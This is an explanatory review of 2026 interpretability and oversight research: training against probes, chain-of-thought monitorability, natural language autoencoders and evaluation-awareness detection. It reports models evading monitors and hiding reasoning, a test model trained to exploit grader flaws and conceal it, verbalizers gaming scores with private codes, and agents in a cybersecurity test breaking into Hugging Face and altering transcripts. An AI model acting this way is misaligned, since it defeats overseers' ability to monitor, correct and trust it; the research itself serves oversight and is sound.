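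That last result is encouraging, but using a frozen copy weakens it as a test of evasion. The reward depends only on the text, so training never directly optimized the activations that an overseer would later read. The model could still have learned to write false corrections that the frozen copy treats as true. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and say that more training might change that.

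Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients. If the data reward a habit, blocking one route to it only makes training find another. Developers should instead remove the reason to learn the habit. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe several ways to do this, one of which subtracts a probe's score *s* from the reward *r*:

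*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

Suppose a good answer earns 5 points and flattery earns 2 more. If 2 points are subtracted when the probe detects flattery, a flattering answer earns 5, the same as a plain one. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers altered 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence, and this kind of subtraction substantially reduced those traits. But flattery that the probe misses would still earn 7 points, so the model still has an incentive to evade the probe.

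Critics of the company make much the same point. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) calls the company's programme an instance of the forbidden technique, arguing that pressure on any interpretability tool eventually degrades it. The post accepts that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply is different from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to prevent this. It would be enough if the tools identified every part correctly, but any part they miss or mislabel can still teach the model the unwanted lesson.

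Goodfire also responds to the objection that interpretability should serve as a final, independent test of a model. It suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute, such as probes, would suit training, and slower, more expressive ones, such as activation oracles, would suit a thorough check before release. The company describes this as hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. It also acknowledges that tools which share assumptions about how networks store information may fail together, which a newly trained linear probe is poorly suited to detect.

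## What overseers of frontier models rely on in 2026

Models designed to be interpretable are still well behind the frontier, so people who oversee the most capable systems have to work with models that were not designed for explanation. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

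Developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text written while planning them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. Monitorability differs somewhat from faithfulness. A chain of thought could leave out most of a calculation and still reveal a plan to cheat, or it could describe 99 harmless steps accurately and leave out the harmful one.

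### Less of the reasoning is written down

AISI tests frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude from these tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. The researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

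Models may ignore their reasoning text when a question is easy for them, and more questions now are. A plan that takes days to work out should still leave traces in that text for a monitor to find, but one that would take a person half an hour might not.

The second property that is weakening is models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning text. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out certain content when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result shows what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models also evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

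The developers report similar changes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If so, a developer who avoids penalising reasoning text in later stages may still end up with a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

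### Anthropic's change of priorities

These changes are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has revised its plans. The team used to focus mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Anthropic needs to explain unwanted behaviour in the models it already has. Its investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which the reasoning text may not reveal.

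Translating activations into text has proved easier. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools that do this, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. So two of the largest groups that tried to explain finished models completely have put that goal aside, at least for now.

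Some newer tools produce lists of concepts. For example, the Jacobian lens applies one linear map to a layer's activations to find the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve this lens in *Circuits Updates*. Other tools produce whole paragraphs, which are easier to read than lists but harder to check.

### Training a model to describe activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for checking a model after it is built, which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The tool describes the model's activations in words. Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Anthropic instead counts a description as good if a second model can reconstruct the activation from it.

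The researchers freeze the model they want to explain and pick one of its layers, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They then train two copies of the model. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces its best guess at the vector, *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of

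‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

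An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Both copies therefore train first on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text that produced each activation. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The model is frozen, so this training can't teach it to hide anything. Only the two copies can learn to game the score, and they sometimes do. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the score kept rising.

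Even readable text can score well on reconstruction without being accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book but tells a reader very little about what the book says.

### Checks that training didn't reward

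Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked several held-out measures during training:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Variance explained (the trained measure) | Rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 |
| Recovering facts that the activation should contain | Improved on five tests, sometimes only slightly (83% to 86% on one) |
| False claims about the text the model was reading | Frequent, and about as frequent at the end |
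| Quality of writing | Fell steadily |
| Score lost when another model paraphrases the description | Small, and no larger at the end |

The descriptions became more informative, but their details did not become more accurate. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, a description might get the dynasty right but name a source that isn't in the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were right more often than isolated ones. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

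They could check these claims only because they had the text. Overseers most want to rely on claims about what the model suspects or intends, but there is no such record to check those against.

Interventions offer a partial check on descriptions of a model's activations. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at a single token. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, while a random change to the activations had less effect. The description had therefore identified something the model was using.

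A similar edit, meant to change the end of a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

Evidence that didn't depend on the tool supported some of the findings. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

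### An audit claim by claim

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed each of 1,517 specific claims in the autoencoder's descriptions to a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse.

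That figure is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%. The high score came from the gist of the descriptions, and most of the details could have been false without affecting it.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on synthetic stories, where the correct description was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, if the verbalizer always writes "red" when the lamp in the story is blue, the reconstructor can learn to turn "red" back into the activation for blue, which makes the reconstruction excellent even though the description is false.

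Paraphrasing might not expose such a code, since a good paraphrase would keep the word "red", but replacing the reconstructor does. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while true claims helped as before. It isn't known whether Anthropic's much larger autoencoders contain such codes, but anyone with a second reconstructor could run the same test on them.

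As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the score used in training, but neither improved the results of the separate claim-by-claim audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the score counted, a simple example of Goodhart's law.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reconstructs the source text from a model's activation. A separate frozen model then answers questions about the reconstructed text, which users can inspect for themselves. The tool outperformed the strongest alternative by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and by up to 9.3 at recovering details. However, recovering the text shows what the model had read, and an overseer usually wants to know how the model interpreted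 it.

### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

The most useful application so far is probably detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use, and auditors can't rely on its output to show that it has recognised the test.

One of Anthropic's tests gives a model information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its reasoning didn't mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

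To measure this, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. They first tried the method on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

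The measure counts a transcript if any one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so it is sensitive to small error rates. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, the measure would count about 5% of transcripts by mistake. A result just above 5% is therefore weak evidence by itself.

Better evidence comes from changing how test-like the situation is. Measured awareness of being tested was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some differences were within the noise. The measure seems to track something real, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.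 In the blackmail evaluation, measured awareness was even lower than the awareness the model had expressed in writing, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

Asking the model directly would be simpler, but the question might create a suspicion, and the answer might not be honest. Activation oracles have a similar weakness, because they can guess from the question. Rewording the question shifted the scores of Anthropic's oracles by up to 10%.

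The descriptions also helped in a mock audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. AI agents using the autoencoder could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the grading system, so finding nothing at one layer is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

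### Keeping readings out of training

All these results come from models that nobody had trained to produce reassuring descriptions. The same condition applies to reasoning text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor this text fragile and ask frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect that ability.

A chain of thought that plays no part in the reward may still be incomplete, and descriptions of activations contain many errors even when they are kept out of training. But training hasn't favoured errors and omissions that look harmless, as it would if the developer penalised whatever a monitor flagged.

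Leaving a reading out of the training loss isn't enough if the developer keeps adjusting the data until the alarms stop. Anthropic's repair of the Russian problem seems much safer. Researchers used the description to find faulty examples, and removing those examples removes the cause of the habit, regardless of how the description reads afterwards.

Developers can also tune a test to the measurement used to check it. If a developer rewrites an evaluation until the autoencoder detects no evaluation awareness, the test may have become realistic, or the new wording may trigger awareness that the autoencoder misses. A second method, such as a probe, would help distinguish these cases.

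In Dingeto's experiments with small models trained on synthetic text, one seemingly natural way to make descriptions more faithful removed information that probes had previously been able to read, and newly fitted probes couldn't recover it. The method was to train the target model so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. The models predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance tests would have missed the change. In the September experiment with refitted probes, new probes still worked after training. Whether probes still work evidently depends a good deal on the training loss.

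Dingeto's alternative is closer to faithfulness by construction. It trains simple linear classifiers together with the target model and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts readable. The correct answers come from the text instead of the model's own descriptions. After this training, a fresh probe could identify the chosen words from the activations of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the training. The verbalizer still stated the words correctly less than half the time. With 512 rare words, one version of the loss fell because the classifiers had learned to predict "absent" every time, and only the fresh probe showed that the words had not become more readable.

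### What an outside evaluator needs

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods require direct access to a model's weights and activations. Developers of frontier models usually keep these private.

An incident in July 2026 shows how little evidence an investigation may have. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their evidence was the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered slightly. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could rerun the model with one detail changed, which is the simplest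 test of a stated reason, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone reading the model's activations.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running at the time.

To confirm an explanation of a model's behaviour, an evaluator needs the weights of the exact version that behaved that way, or at least a way to run interventions on it. An evaluator also needs the weights to train a natural language autoencoder, because both of its parts start as copies of the target model. Without them, an outsider can't train the second reconstructor that would expose a private code. Earlier versions of the model would also help, because the best method in Szablewski and colleagues' tests compared activations from before and after a behaviour appeared.

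An evaluator can't tell from the weights whether a developer trained on a reading, so the evaluator also needs training records. For reasoning text, the evaluator can check fairly directly by deleting the reasoning from a sample of recorded training episodes and recalculating the reward. If any reward changes, the reasoning was influencing it. If none changes, the evaluator can rule out direct pressure on the reasoning in those episodes, though rewards for final answers may still have changed it, because the same weights produce both. Records of which model versions the developer rejected, and why, would show whether monitors had influenced the choice.

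Access to training data can matter just as much if evaluators know where to look. In Anthropic's mock audit, agents that could search only the pretraining data found the documents behind the hidden behaviour almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training.

An evaluator needs tests that the developer hasn't used. They might look for a new kind of influence in written reasons, or check descriptions of activations with a separately trained reconstructor.
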